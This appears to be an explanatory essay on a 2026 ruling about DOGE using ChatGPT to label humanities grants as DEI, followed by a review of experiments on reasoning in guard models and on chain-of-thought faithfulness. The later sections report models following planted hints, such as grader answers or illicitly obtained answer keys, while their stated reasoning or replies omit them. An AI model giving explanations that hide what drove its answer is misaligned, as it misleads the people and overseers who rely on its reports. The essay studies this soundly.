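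ChatGPT received none of the applications, expert assessments or project websites, and neither official had read the applications. Cavanaugh testified that they looked at the description, the size of the grant and whether any money remained unspent. He considered the descriptions thorough, but they were a poor basis for judging a project's methods or scholarly value.

The explanation Fox received also came after the verdict. A language model writes one token at a time, so once it has written "Yes." it goes on to explain a yes. Some versions of ChatGPT can reason out of the user's sight before they answer, though, and the ruling doesn't identify the version Fox used. The explanation was also short, since 120 characters is only about 20 words. That is enough to mention a feature of the project, but rarely enough to state a standard and show that the project meets it.

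### The answers

The ruling reproduces dozens of ChatGPT's replies. Six of them show the range:

| Project | Answer | Reason ChatGPT gave |
|---|---|---|
| Anthology of short fiction about the Holocaust by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union | Yes | It explores Jewish writers' engagement with the Holocaust, with themes of witnessing, memory and resilience |
| Restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | Yes | It preserves and celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
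| History of how the plastics industry got cities to rewrite their building and waste codes | Yes | The industry influenced officials to favour plastics |
| Edition of the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome | Yes | It "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
| Discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences | Yes | It recognises the contributions of Chinese American veterans |
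| Discussions of war literature for veterans and other people in West Texas | No | It "focuses on veterans" |

Each reason repeats something from the project's description and leaves out the rule that would connect it to DEI. For the anthology, a reader might guess that any project about a minority counts. That rule doesn't cover the Dutch house, which would need something like "any project about heritage", and neither rule covers the plastics industry. The character limit doesn't fully explain the missing rules, because the plastics reply ran to nearly 180 characters, well over the limit, and still only summarised the description and added "#DEI".

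The two veterans' projects come close to a counterfactual test, because they share a subject and only one concerns an ethnic minority. McMahon concluded that race explained the different answers. That is the most likely explanation, but the projects differed in other ways, since one discussed war literature and the other military service. Deleting "Chinese American" from the description and running the prompt again would have been a better test.

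McMahon's two comments on the rationales are hard to reconcile. At one point she suspects that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox wanted and supplied reasons to satisfy him. If so, the rationales did not give the real reasons for its answers. Later she writes that in hundreds of cases the rationale makes clear that ChatGPT answered yes solely because of race, gender or another protected trait. The text of a rationale alone can't establish that.

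Her ruling didn't depend on it, though, because Fox had copied the rationales word for word into his lists and defended them under oath. One grant would have funded a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people during Reconstruction. Fox agreed with ChatGPT that the film was DEI and explained, "It's focused on a singular race," which made race his own stated reason regardless of what had produced ChatGPT's answer.

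### How many grants the label affected

McMahon counts 1,057 grants that DOGE identified as DEI and cancelled on that basis. She doesn't say how many grants Fox ran through ChatGPT, but her citations to his spreadsheet run from row 2 to row 1163. If each grant had one row, that would make 1,162 grants, and 1,057 is 91% of that. This is at best a rough guess at how often ChatGPT answered yes, because Fox's final lists combined its answers with ratings from NEH staff, and the 1,057 may include grants that staff had flagged.

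A higher figure, 97%, describes the cancellations as a whole. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and left only about 40 Biden-era grants in place. The cancelled grants include roughly 420 that DOGE never marked as DEI. McMahon found that DOGE cancelled those because they dated from the previous administration.

These figures suggest that avoiding the DEI label offered little protection. If DOGE cancelled about 420 unmarked grants and kept about 40, an unmarked grant had roughly a nine in ten chance of being cancelled. Even if the Historic Albany Foundation had proved that its planned restoration of the Dutch house had nothing to do with DEI, it would probably have lost the money.

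### From the spreadsheet to the letters

Fox sent Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, lists with one column for the label and another headed "DEI Rationale". McDonald didn't know that ChatGPT had written the rationales, and later testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel.

McDonald read some of the rationales critically. On 1 April he emailed Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant if the rationale showed no DEI component. One project would have digitised a medical library's flap books, which have movable parts on their pages. ChatGPT's rationale was that the project promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". When lawyers showed McDonald this rationale, he said that it "mischaracterizes the grant". Even a poor rationale gave him something to dispute, whereas with only a yes for each grant, he would have had to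 look up the project before he could object.

McDonald conceded in the same email that the decision belonged to DOGE, and Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox both rejected McDonald's recommendation. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither Fox nor the government's lawyers identified any grant that he had spared because he disagreed with the rationale.

The grant recipients learned less than McDonald did. DOGE staff drafted the termination letters and sent them under his name. One version said that the recipient's grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and that the NEH was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. It didn't mention DEI or ChatGPT. The editors of the Roman laws couldn't dispute the label on their grant because nobody had told them about it.

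The lawsuits didn't reveal the labels immediately either. The government first produced 27 documents as its record of the decision, and none covered the use of AI. In December 2025 McMahon ordered the government to complete the record. It then handed over about 3,700 more documents, including material on the keyword searches and ChatGPT.

### The ruling

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the grant recipients on three grounds:

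- **DOGE had no legal authority.** Congress gave the NEH's chair power over its grants, and no statute gave DOGE any.
- **The cancellations violated the First Amendment.** NEH grants support private speech. A new administration can set lawful priorities for future funding, but it can't withdraw grants because it dislikes the views it sees in them or associates them with a political opponent.
- **The cancellations violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection.** DOGE had used race, religion, sex and other protected traits to choose which grants to end.

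The government had suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this argument, comparing it to the comedian Flip Wilson's line "The devil made me do it". She reasoned that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the results, so for constitutional purposes the classifications were the government's own. Other courts don't have to follow a district judge, but this reasoning could apply to any agency that acts on a model's labels. Officials would then be responsible for a decision even if they didn't know how the model reached its answer.

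The government opposed a class action, arguing that the court would have to examine whether DOGE had properly characterised each grant as DEI. McMahon replied that many of the labels were obviously wrong, but that this did not matter because DOGE cancelled every grant that carried the label. On that reasoning, the cancellations would have been just as unlawful if the classifier had identified DEI projects perfectly. The accuracy tests that London recommends for medical AI would not have exposed the problem, which lay in how the government used the labels.

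McMahon did not decide the claim that comes closest to a demand for reasons. The grant recipients had argued that mass cancellation without individual consideration was "arbitrary and capricious". Under that test, a US agency must examine the relevant information and give a satisfactory explanation for its actions. Recent Supreme Court emergency orders had made it doubtful that her court could hear the claim, and winning it would not have given the recipients anything more. So the ruling doesn't establish that an agency must explain a yes-or-no classification or forbid agencies to sort grants with a language model.

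McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations. She also ordered it to withdraw the termination notices and tell every affected recipient about the ruling, including those who had not sued. She did not order immediate payment, and the NEH can still end a grant on lawful, individual grounds.

The government appealed on 6 July, according to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the organisations that sued. ACLS told grant recipients that the government still had to comply during the appeal, and urged them to apply for reinstatement by 13 July. A higher court could uphold some of McMahon's grounds and reject others. If it upheld only the finding about DOGE's authority, for example, her answer to the ChatGPT argument would carry less weight.

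### What fuller reasons might have changed

If Fox had defined DEI in writing and told ChatGPT to quote the words in each description that met the definition before it answered, the Dutch house grant would probably not have been labeled DEI, because there would have been nothing to quote. If ChatGPT had still said yes, a reviewer could have seen in seconds that nothing in the description supported the answer.

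For the Holocaust anthology, by contrast, the quotation would have been easy to find, because the description says that the writers are Jewish. The problem would have shown up in the definition. Fox would have had to write that a focus on a minority counts against a project, and a government lawyer who read that sentence could have recognised the danger before the letters went out. Instead, it took a year of litigation to establish what the criterion was.

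It is much less certain that anyone at DOGE would have changed course. Fox and Cavanaugh dismissed the acting chairman's objections, and DOGE cancelled hundreds of grants that had no DEI label. The keyword searches led to similar choices without a language model. One of the "Craziest Grants" was a virtual reality project about Native American history at two ancient sites in the Southwest. Officials would also have violated the First Amendment if they had read every application carefully and applied the same criterion.

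The case is also a poor guide to how often ChatGPT gets such labels wrong. McMahon chose many of her examples to show how incoherent the answers could be, which was reasonable in a ruling, but they aren't a representative sample. To measure an error rate, people would have to agree on a definition of DEI and check the whole spreadsheet against it. Nobody ran the same descriptions through a prompt that asked for the reasoning first, so we can't tell from the court record whether ChatGPT would have given different answers. Finding out takes experiments in which researchers change only whether, or when, the model writes out its reasoning.

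## Experiments on whether written reasoning improves the label

A model that reasons before it answers receives the same text as a model that answers immediately, so any gain in accuracy must come from how it processes that text. Most experiments on whether reasoning improves accuracy use guard models, because researchers already have large sets of messages that people have labelled as harmful or harmless.

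### Information and computation

Suppose $X$ is an application to the rent fund, $Y$ is the correct decision, and $R$ is the reasoning that a model writes about the application. The model produces $R$ from $X$, its own fixed weights and some random sampling. The weights and the sampling contain nothing about this tenant, so a perfect reader who already has the application would learn nothing more about the correct decision from the reasoning. In the notation of information theory,

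$$I(Y; R \mid X) = 0$$

where the left-hand side is the information that $R$ carries about $Y$ beyond what $X$ already provides. The equation no longer holds if the model looks something up while it reasons, such as the tenant's employment record.

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, calls this result "almost definitional" and points out that it does not account for computation. The numbers 7,387 and 83 determine their quotient, 89, but most people need paper to work it out. A language model is similarly limited because it passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which restricts how much it can work out before it gives a label. If it writes out its reasoning first, each new token gives it another pass, and it can use the results it has already written.

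If the fund counts Carla's severance as income, for example, the model has to divide $6,000 by six, add her benefits and compare the total with the limit. Writing down "$1,000" after the division makes the addition easier. A message that threatens to kill someone needs no such working, because a model can recognise the threat in one pass. Reasoning should therefore help most when a rule has several steps and each step depends on the one before. It can also do harm, since a mistake in an early step carries over into the later ones. (Some guard models take extra steps in their hidden states without writing anything, which a later section covers.)

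Early evidence fitted this prediction. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) compares direct answers with chains of thought for 14 models on 20 datasets, and finds large gains mainly in maths and logic. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, reasoning made almost no difference unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign. The models are now old, but the result gave researchers a reason to doubt that reasoning would help a model decide whether a message is harmful.

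### The same guard model with and without reasoning

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, trained guard models to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o existing conversations with their correct labels and asked it to write the reasoning steps leading from each conversation to its label. This produced about 127,000 examples, averaging 3.6 steps each.

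Na used 127,465 of these examples to train two versions of each base model, one that writes reasoning steps before the labels and one that writes only the labels. Both versions had the same data and training schedule, and Na trained each one three times. Each model had to decide whether a request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal.

The table gives F1 scores averaged over these three tasks. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful items that the model flags. A model with perfect precision but only 10% recall therefore scores 18 out of 100.

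| Base model | Parameters | With reasoning | Label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | Cannot write text | 82.90 |

For Llama, the difference of 0.07 points is much smaller than the variation between training runs. T5 did far worse with reasoning. Na suspects this is because T5 learned to continue from GPT-4o's reasoning but had to continue from its own, weaker reasoning when tested. Na therefore treats the T5 result only as supporting evidence.

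ModernBERT is an encoder, a language model that reads the whole input at once and gives its answer through classification heads. Na released the trained version as LeanGuard. LeanGuard scored slightly higher than the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of GuardReasoner (82.05 and 82.50) with about a hundredth of the computation. This shows that a small label-only model can be good enough for these tests. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, as Na acknowledges, because LeanGuard also has a different architecture and newer pretraining.

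Na never trained a label-only version of the 3-billion-parameter model and only compared GuardReasoner's version with LeanGuard, so the experiment does not fully support the conclusion that reasoning doesn't help "at both 1.24B and 3B". Na also argues that a reasoning guard is no more robust to mistakes in its training labels, but did not train one on corrupted labels to compare with LeanGuard, which still scored 80.56 after Na corrupted 30% of its labels.

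### Whether the verdict comes before the reasoning

Na attributes the Llama result to the guard effectively reaching its verdict before it starts writing, with the reasoning only justifying that verdict. This is plausible because GPT-4o already had the correct labels when it wrote the training examples. But Na's evidence for this explanation is weaker than the comparison of scores.

Na had the guard write its reasoning several times for each input and took a majority vote. The verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. This measures how stable the verdict is across repeated attempts at reasoning, but not how often it differs from the verdict the guard would have given without reasoning. On Carla's application, a model might answer "pay" without reasoning and "refuse" every time it works out her monthly income. Resampling would show no change, even though the reasoning had reversed the decision.

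Even if reasoning changed only 5% of immediate answers, it could still be useful. If 15% of the immediate answers were wrong and every change were a correction, reasoning would remove a third of the errors.

Na also trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the guard's hidden state at the moment of the verdict, then applied it to earlier points in the reasoning. The probe's confidence that the content was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end. The guard may already have decided by the start, or the probe may be responding to a dangerous subject, such as explosives, which is present from the first word whatever the verdict. The 0.67 is also odd because Na reports elsewhere that the guard's own scores cluster near 0 and 1 by the time it gives its verdict, so the probe may be measuring something other than the verdict.

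In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) interrupted a model after each token of its reasoning, made it answer, and recorded the probability of each label. In one example, a Llama model first gave a harmless message a 9% probability of being unsafe, so an immediate answer would have been right, but by the end of its reasoning the probability had risen to 99%.

The same rise appeared on average across false positives, which are harmless items that a model flags. That average exaggerates the effect, because the researchers selected cases that had ended with a high probability. Still, the single example shows that the verdict isn't always fixed in advance. A proper test of Na's explanation would apply this method to Na's guard before it writes anything, then compare its first and last labels case by case.

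The comparison of scores is valid whatever the explanation. Reasoning could change many of the guard's verdicts and still leave its F1 at 81, if it makes about as many right verdicts wrong as it corrects. The next section covers tests of whether written reasons reflect what determined the answer.

### Recall when false alarms must be rare

An average score can hide false alarms, which matter a lot to operators. A guard model on a popular service checks mostly harmless messages, so even a small false-alarm rate blocks many innocent users. Operators therefore often raise the guard's blocking threshold until it flags no more than, say, 1% of harmless messages, then measure how many harmful ones it still catches.

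When both guards were set to block about 1% of harmless messages, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. On a service with 10,000 harmless messages and 1,000 harmful ones, each would block about 100 harmless messages, but LeanGuard would stop 448 harmful ones and the reasoning guard 101. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because LeanGuard is an encoder and the reasoning guard is a model that writes text.

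Chegini and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. They trained Llama-3-8B on GuardReasoner's data and tested it with and without reasoning when it classified. With false alarms held to 1%, it caught 40.0% of harmful items when it answered directly and 13.8% when it reasoned first. They found the same pattern in general models not trained for the task, and in a second task, detecting answers that a source document doesn't support. Reasoning tended to raise overall accuracy in these tests, so worse overall performance doesn't by itself explain why the models caught less under a strict limit on false alarms.

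This happens because, after reasoning, most scores are close to 0 or 1, including those for mistakes. If the guard gives a harmless message a 99.9% probability of being unsafe, that message ranks above many harmful ones, and raising the threshold will drop those harmful ones first. When the guard answers directly, its mistakes tend to get scores between 0.3 and 0.7, where a threshold can filter them out.

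Classifiers with human reviewers could have the same problem. If the rent fund sends every refusal with confidence below 90% to an official, reasoning may raise the classifier's confidence in a wrong refusal from 70% to 99%, so the official would not review it.

Asking a model to state its confidence in words makes detection worse. On several datasets, models scored this way caught no harmful or unsupported items when the researchers limited false alarms to 1%. Combining the label probabilities from the direct and reasoned answers kept both the higher accuracy and the better recall. But this requires running the model both ways on every message, so operators lose the speed and low cost that attract them to label-only classifiers.

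### Gains from prompting a model to reason

Several studies report that reasoning makes moderation more accurate, but many of their headline figures compare models that also differ in other ways. The largest version of GuardReasoner scored 20.84 F1 points higher on average than LLaMA Guard 3, a label-only guard from Meta. The two models were trained on different data, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of reasoning alone.

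Liu and colleagues also tested two general models with and without an instruction to reason first. This is a much better comparison because neither model was retrained between the two conditions. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 70.00 to 78.00 on harmful requests and from 69.41 to 74.45 on harmful replies, which is good evidence that reasoning can help with this kind of label. But a similar model may gain almost nothing from it, since GPT-4's F1 rose by only 0.31 and 0.56 points.

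Memes are harder to classify because their meaning often depends on the picture and caption together. Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, prompted nine models to classify memes with and without a chain of thought. They measured performance with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common categories equal weight. Reasoning raised the average score by 0.022 on a set of hateful memes in English and by 0.079 on a set of Arabic memes sorted into four categories, including propaganda.

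Part of the Arabic gain came from getting models to attempt the task properly. Without reasoning, one Llama model put about 95% of the Arabic images in the "not-meme" category. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout did worse on the Arabic memes when they reasoned.

### Gains from training a model to reason

Kmainasi and colleagues then trained a model on the same memes, with and without reasoning written by GPT-4.1. Both versions learned to explain their labels, so the added reasoning was the main difference. It raised macro-F1 from 0.77 to 0.78 on the English memes and from 0.51 to 0.54 on the Arabic memes. These gains are small, and the researchers' significance tests covered later stages of training, not this step. On the Arabic memes, a classification head that gave no explanation was more accurate than their final model (76.6% against 72.8%), although the final model had a slightly higher macro-F1.

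Reasoning improved the labels more in *CARO* (Wu, Lu and Mou, 2026), a study of Chinese posts in six categories. Experienced human moderators often compare a difficult post with earlier ones, and the researchers trained a model to do the same. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, wrote each training example from a post and the 32 labelled posts most similar to it. The trained model writes its own comparable cases before it decides, without looking up old posts.

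The paper's headline gain of 24.9 F1 points is relative to the base model before any training. Ordinary training on the labels alone accounts for most of it:

| How the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| No further training | 64.3 |
| Labels only | 84.2 |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 80.0 |
| Chain of thought, then reinforcement learning | 81.6 |
| CARO's comparisons with similar cases | 89.2 |

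Ordinary reasoning again did worse than training on labels alone, by 4.2 points. CARO did 5.0 points better than label-only training, with the gains in the categories whose boundaries are least clear. F1 rose from 70.7 to 81.2 on biased speech but fell slightly on gambling and pornography, which the label-only model already handled well.

This is the strongest result in favour of reasoning, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of training. Training on DeepSeek R1's comparisons may have taught CARO more about the categories than labels could, and CARO might have kept that advantage even if it had answered immediately. Wu and colleagues did not report how CARO performs when it answers without writing comparisons first. They also used English datasets, but there they compared CARO only with the untrained base model.

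*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes ARBITER, a guard model that writes the best case that a message is safe, then the best case that it is unsafe, and weighs the two. The researchers also changed the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The usual loss averages over every token, so a single label counts for very little next to dozens of tokens of reasoning. Their version averages each part of the output separately and gives the label more weight.

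They trained models on three datasets and tested each on all three. Averaging their F1 scores over those nine combinations gives:

| What the model writes before the label | Usual loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.3 | Not tested |
| Ordinary reasoning | 69.7 | 78.9 |
| A case for each side, then a comparison | 73.4 | 79.9 |

With the usual loss, both kinds of reasoning made the model considerably worse. With the new loss, ARBITER scored 1.6 points higher than the label-only model, but nobody trained a label-only model with the new loss. It might have helped that model too, because the model also had to output fixed formatting and the phrases that made a message unsafe, and those tokens competed with its label. A 1.6-point improvement would have eliminated ARBITER's advantage.

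These results also suggest another explanation for Na's finding. Na trained the Llama guard to reproduce the whole text, including the reasoning, so the labels may have had too little influence on the training. Reasoning might have helped slightly, but with the gain cancelled out by weaker training on the labels. GuardReasoner's extra training stage, which rewards correct verdicts on difficult examples, gives this explanation only limited support. After that stage, the 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner scored 0.63 points higher than Na's label-only model.

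Two people read ARBITER's reasoning for 200 messages and found that its comparison of the two sides agreed with its final label in about 85% of them. ARBITER is roughly ten times slower than a version that doesn't reason, taking 0.66 seconds per message instead of 0.07.

### Rules with several steps

Na predicts that reasoning should help with policies that involve several steps or combine several rules. The usual moderation tests rarely include such policies. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that comes closer to including them. In one task, a model has to find every violation in a post, such as both the racism and the sexism in a single insult. In the other, it judges the same posts under four sets of rules. The rules for live chat at an esports event, for example, forbid insults about gender but allow general insults. A model has to identify what kind of attack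 a comment contains and whom it targets, and then check whether the rules forbid that combination.

The researchers tested two models with and without "thinking mode", in which a model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Coverage is the average share of a post's violations that the model found.

| | DeepSeek-v3.1, off | DeepSeek-v3.1, on | GLM-4.5, off | GLM-4.5, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
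| Finding every violation, macro-F1 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Finding every violation, coverage | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Changing rules, average F1 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Seconds per post | 9.7 | 70.0 | 4.6 | 11.2 |

Thinking made both models worse at finding every violation. Dong and colleagues suggest that thinking leads models away from the literal instructions, and recommend switching it off for rule-based moderation. But the task with changing rules is a better test of whether a model follows instructions, and on that task thinking raised DeepSeek's score by 0.05 and lowered GLM's by 0.02. These results from only two models neither confirm nor refute Na's prediction.

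The benchmark may also favour DeepSeek's direct answers. Votes by three models, including DeepSeek-v3.1, determined many of the correct labels, and people decided the cases where all three disagreed. If DeepSeek voted with thinking off, its direct answers would match those labels more often for that reason alone. GLM-4.5 was not one of the three models, and its scores on the first task fell less than DeepSeek's.

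Qian and colleagues found a slight drop when models reasoned about law, medicine and finance, but this doesn't settle the question either. Although these fields have complicated rules, their questions don't necessarily require a model to combine several rules, and a model may be able to answer many questions by recognising a familiar pattern.

Du and colleagues tested 23 models on 8,742 medical cases from 15 datasets. They made every model decide immediately, without writing any reasoning, for example by starting a general model's reply with "The answer is". The best models did well on tasks that consist mostly of text. On diagnosis and other clinical judgments, Gemma4-31B-IT got 80.1% right and the newer version of Jev got 76.8%.

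Jev was much weaker when the evidence was mostly numbers, such as blood pressure readings taken over several minutes. Its two versions got 35.9% and 39.4% right on those tasks. On a dataset of fetal heart-rate measurements, they scored between 20.7% and 27.6%, whereas always choosing the most common answer would have scored 53.5%.

Poor results on numerical tasks are expected under the computational argument when a model can't write down intermediate results. But the study never had models reason before answering, so it can't show whether reasoning would have helped. Gemma4-31B-IT also had to answer immediately and got 58.1% of the numerical cases right, so the lack of written reasoning can't fully explain Jev's low scores.

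## Experiments on whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

Researchers can use an answer key to check whether reasoning makes a model's labels more accurate, but not whether the stated reasoning is the model's real reason for a label, because nobody has a record of the real reason to compare it with. A model's decision is the result of billions of arithmetic operations, and researchers can't reliably translate these into a statement such as "refused because of the template".

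Researchers test explanations indirectly. They plant a cue in the input and check whether the explanation mentions it, alter the written reasoning and check whether the label changes, or change the input and check whether the explanation predicts the new label. Any of these tests can expose an unfaithful explanation, but an explanation that passes them may still leave out something that influenced the label.

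### Planting a cue

Suppose the rent fund takes an application its classifier would approve and adds a line saying an experienced official would refuse it. If the classifier then refuses the application and its explanation mentions only missing papers, the explanation has left out what changed the decision.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test for chains of thought in 2023. They biased the prompt, for instance by arranging the worked examples so that the correct answers followed a pattern. According to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the models' answers followed the bias, but their chains of thought gave other reasons.

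In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning models, using six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer. These figures come from *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which extends the experiment to 12 models with public weights.

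Young put 498 questions to each model, once without a hint and once with each of six hints. One hint cited a Stanford professor, another cited an answer the model had supposedly given before, and others appeared to come from the answer key or the automatic grader. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer. Young could score five of the six kinds of hint from the text. Those five moved a model to the wrong answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of the total. The faithfulness rate is the share of those runs in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint. It ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and averaged 69.7%.

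The rate depends heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young scored every run in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The other accepted any reasoning containing keywords such as "professor said" and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
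|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

In its chain of thought, a model might mention the professor, say it will solve the problem independently, and then give the professor's answer. Keyword matching would classify that as faithful. The stricter question put to Claude Sonnet 4 is closer to what an applicant would want to know, but the answer is still one model's judgment of another model's text.

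DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost double the 39% that Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The scores are also somewhat noisy, because on a hard question a model that could give either of two answers may give the hinted one by chance. The test would then count its reasoning as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint, even though the hint had no influence.

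By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in about 87.5% of cases, but in the final replies shown to users in only about 28.6%. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in its reasoning in 93.0% of cases and never in its replies. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for one answer, and a short reply has little room for anything else. Either way, an operator who shows people only the reply hides most of the evidence that a hint mattered.

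### Altering the written reasoning

If a model's label depends on its written reasoning, changing the reasoning should sometimes change the label. Lanham and colleagues tested this with a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight multiple-choice tests. They cut off each chain of thought after every sentence and asked the model for its answer. The full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three tests of school-level science, and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. When they inserted a mistake into the reasoning instead, the tests ranked similarly by how much the answer depended on the reasoning.

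Two further tests altered the written reasoning. Replacing it with rows of dots gave the model the same number of extra passes but no gain in accuracy, so the model was not using those passes for unwritten calculations that improved its answers. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged, which is evidence against the model hiding information in its phrasing.

Na reaches a similar conclusion about a guard model that reversed its verdict on about 5% of inputs, although rerunning the reasoning is a weaker test than removing it.

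Written reasoning can be faithful even when the model's answer doesn't depend on it, and the reverse is also possible. A model may recognise a death threat immediately and then correctly write that the message threatens to kill someone. Cutting off that reasoning wouldn't change the label, even though it gives the real reason for it. In Young's experiment, reasoning that led a model to the professor's answer could fail to mention the professor. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to learn the model's real reasoning, so they could only rule out particular kinds of failure.

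The researchers also found that larger models depended less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model, which often gave the same answer without it.

Another approach is to have people read the reasoning and judge whether it is faithful. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two specialists do this for more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models. The specialists judged as unfaithful 23% of the chains that ended in a correct answer (185 of 790) and 52% of those that ended in a wrong answer (204 of 393). An operator who checks only whether labels are right would therefore miss many cases of unfaithful reasoning.

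It's less clear that the fault was unfaithfulness. The specialists could see only the text, so they looked for signs such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations. But a model can leave out a step that its computation also skipped, and a complete, orderly argument can still be invented. Their labels are better evidence about whether the reasoning supports the answer than about whether it produced the answer.

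### Predicting the next label

Planted cues reveal nothing about a model that ignores them, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that newer models increasingly ignore them. The paper instead tests whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict how the model will treat similar cases, as a faithful explanation should. If the rent fund's classifier refuses Ana and explains that her income is above $2,000, an observer should predict that it would pay an otherwise identical applicant who earns $1,900.

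The test has four steps:

1. The model under test labels a case and explains the label.
2. A second model, the predictor, sees the case, the label and a similar new case. It guesses how the first model will label the new case.
3. The predictor guesses again, this time with the explanation.
4. The first model labels the new case, which shows whether each guess was right.

The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. In six of the datasets, the label is whether a person has heart disease, has diabetes, will have a recurrence of breast cancer, will leave their job, earns more than $50,000, or accepted a bank's offer. For these six, the new case in each pair was another record from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features. The seventh dataset consists of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. Eighteen models,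 including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, labelled and explained the cases, sometimes giving the explanation before the label and sometimes after it. Five models acted as predictors.

A predictor that is usually right without help has little room to improve, so the researchers divide the improvement by the room available. If $A_0$ is the predictors' accuracy without explanations and $A_1$ is their accuracy with them, the normalized simulatability gain is

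$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

Suppose explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 80% to 86%. Without explanations, the predictors got 20% of cases wrong. The explanations removed 6 of those 20 points, so the gain is 30%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean the explanations made the predictions less accurate.

Every model's explanations helped on average, eliminating between 11.0% and 36.5% of the predictors' errors.

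| Model that explained | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

The last column counts explanations after which all five predictors guessed wrong about what the model would do next. Between about 5% and 15% of explanations fell into this group, depending on the model, and the rate for the best model in the table was about one in 17. "Highly misleading" may be too strong for some of these explanations, because the definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right before they read the explanation.

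Averages also hide large differences between subjects. Across all the models, the gain was 42.8% on diabetes and only 6.0% on the self-driving car dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B's gain on those dilemmas was −30.4%, which means predictors would have done better to ignore its explanations.

Gains rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, but showed no clear trend with size among the commercial models. Asking GPT-5.2 to reason for longer made no measurable difference. For the Qwen models, the explanations written for users (135 words on average) were more useful to the predictors than the chains of thought (722 words). This seems to conflict with Young's finding that reasoning reveals more than the reply. The results may differ because Young asked for an answer, while Mayne and colleagues asked for an assessment and a list of the most important factors.

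### What a correct prediction shows about causes

An explanation might help a predictor even if it contains nothing specific to the model that wrote it. Predictors tended to expect the label to change more often than it did. When the model's label stayed the same, the predictor gpt-oss-20b wrongly expected a change 35.4% of the time without an explanation and 18.2% of the time with one. Perhaps any sensible paragraph supporting the first label would have had the same effect.

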